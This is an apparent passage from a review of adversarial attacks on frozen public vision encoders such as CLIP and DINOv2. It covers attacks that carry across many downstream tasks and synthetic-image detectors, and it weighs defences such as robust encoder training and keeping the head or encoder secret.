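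Sharing a frozen public encoder among many applications also creates a security problem, because each application contains an exact copy of a component that any attacker can download.

### One encoder, many tasks

Arakelyan and colleagues showed with image classifiers that an attacker who has only the encoder's weights can do almost as much damage as one who also knows the head. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, extended the test to very different tasks. Their perturbations disturb both the encoder's final features and its attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of an image.

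At a budget of 2/255, the attack changed the output of a vision transformer classifier for 98.4% of images, compared with 99.9% for PGD with access to the labels. In a retrieval test with CLIP at the same budget, the correct caption was missing from the top ten results for 99.3% of perturbed images. The other tests used 8/255. CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs by matching them to written class names fell to 0%, and these are the results for the remaining tasks:

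| Task | Encoder | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning (similarity to human captions) | CLIP | 1.29 | 0.07 |
| Segmentation (overlap with the true regions) | DINOv2 | 0.42 | 0.008 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | DINOv2 | 0.49 | 1.46 |

The attack did as much damage to segmentation as one designed for that task. It did less damage to depth estimation than an attack aimed at the depth head, which raised the error to 2.60. Disturbing the final features did the most damage to classification and retrieval, while disturbing the attention mattered more for captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on where things are in the image.

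For a given image, encoder and budget, Silva and colleagues' attack produces the same perturbation whatever the head, so every application built on that encoder is exposed to it. They did not show one perturbed image defeating all five kinds of task, because the tasks used three families of encoder and different datasets. The perturbations are much less effective against other encoders. Those computed on a CLIP transformer defeated image-to-text retrieval only 2.4% of the time with one other image-and-text model, 5.5% with another, and 6.4% with a convolutional version of CLIP.

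### Detectors of synthetic images

Photographs and captions are close to the data these encoders learned from. An attack is harder when the head uses the features for a different task, such as telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. Many recent detectors consist of a frozen public encoder and a small head. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked three such detectors at 8/255, using images from nine image generators and a set of real photographs.

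They compared attackers with different knowledge. One knew the entire detector. Two others knew only the encoder: one trained a substitute head on real and generated images, and the other pushed the features away from their original values, as Arakelyan and colleagues had done. The table gives the share of correctly classified images for which each attack changed the detector's answer.

| Detector's encoder | Whole detector known | Encoder known, substitute head | Encoder known, features pushed away |
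|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Swin | 100% | 99% | 51% |
| DINOv2 | 62% | 56% | 28% |

For the detectors built on CLIP and Swin, hiding the head made almost no difference against an attacker who trained a substitute. The figures of about 50% in the last column are what random guessing would produce, since a detector has only two answers, so they aren't evidence of partial protection. A better measure is the probability that the detector rates a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one. Pushing the features away lowered this probability from 0.88 to 0.54 for the CLIP detector, barely better than chance. The substitute head let the attacker reverse the detector's answers.

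Musso and colleagues then varied what the attacker got wrong about the CLIP detector:

| What the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A detector head with one layer or three, instead of two | 98% to 99% |
| Only 100 real and 100 generated images for the substitute head | 98.5% |
| Training images from different sources | 85% |
| Different sources, and no knowledge of the detector's augmentation | 70% |

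Changing the shape of the head hardly helped the defender. Training the head on unusual data helped more, but the attack still succeeded 70% of the time.

The attack transferred less well to detectors with a different encoder. It succeeded about 56% of the time between CLIP and Swin. Perturbations computed on either of those changed the DINOv2 detector's answers for only 8% to 10% of images, but they lowered its probability of ranking a pair of images correctly from 0.83 to between 0.60 and 0.65. Perturbations computed on DINOv2 worked on 31% of images for the CLIP detector and 28% for the Swin detector.

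Musso and colleagues attribute DINOv2's resistance to stable self-supervised features and a smoother loss, but other results make this doubtful. At the same budget, Kowalczuk and colleagues reduced the accuracy of classifiers on frozen DINOv2 features to 0%, and Silva and colleagues nearly erased its segmentation performance. Musso and colleagues ran PGD for only 14 steps, which was probably too few, since the attack had access to every weight and still failed on 38% of images. In the transfer test, the mismatch between encoders most likely protected the DINOv2 detector. Stronger transferred attacks exist, such as the one by Wu, Tan and colleagues.

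### Repairing the encoder once for every task

If the publisher of a shared encoder makes its features stable under attack, every head that uses it benefits, including those built by engineers who lack the resources for adversarial training. DeACL, a label-free method by Zhang and colleagues, shows that an ordinary head can become robust this way.

Every task also shares the drawbacks of the repair. Robust training lowers accuracy on clean inputs, so a medical classifier that nobody is attacking would become less accurate to make a content filter safer. The repair also changes the encoder's features, which may no longer work with the existing heads. DeACL would reduce this problem because it trains the new encoder to produce features close to the old one's, but its published results come from newly trained heads. The repair also doesn't protect copies of the old encoder that are already in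 use.

Lei and colleagues make the most direct attempt at a single repair, aiming to tune once and defend every later task without losing clean accuracy. However, one of their system's three encoders learns only from the engineer's own data, so the system does not quite repair a shared encoder. On photographs of house numbers, with public encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose from 66.41% to 94.59%. Much of that gain probably comes from training on house numbers rather than from any repair. The weaker protection on traffic signs after tuning on CIFAR-10 suggests that robustness carries over only partly to new tasks.

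A robust public encoder is still the cheapest protection for engineers who cannot train their own, if they can accept lower accuracy. The protection will not be permanent, because attackers can download the robust encoder as easily as the old one and look for its remaining weaknesses.

### What secrecy protects

If the head is secret, an attacker cannot compute the exact loss of the finished system and must either build a substitute or disturb the features in general. This makes it harder to force a particular wrong answer, but it does not prevent wrong answers. Secretly rotating the features before they reach the head would not prevent them either. A rotation can stop another engineer's head from working, but it leaves distances unchanged, so a perturbation that moves the features far before the rotation moves them just as far after it.

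Keeping the choice of encoder secret gives more protection, judging by how poorly attacks transfer to DINOv2 and between image-and-text models. But only a few public encoders are widely used, so an attacker can prepare a perturbation for each. Fine-tuning the encoder privately gives the defender weights the attacker doesn't have, but Lei and colleagues note that perturbations prepared on the public version can still work afterwards. Training a private encoder from scratch avoids sharing one with the attacker, but the defender loses the benefits of reusing a public encoder.
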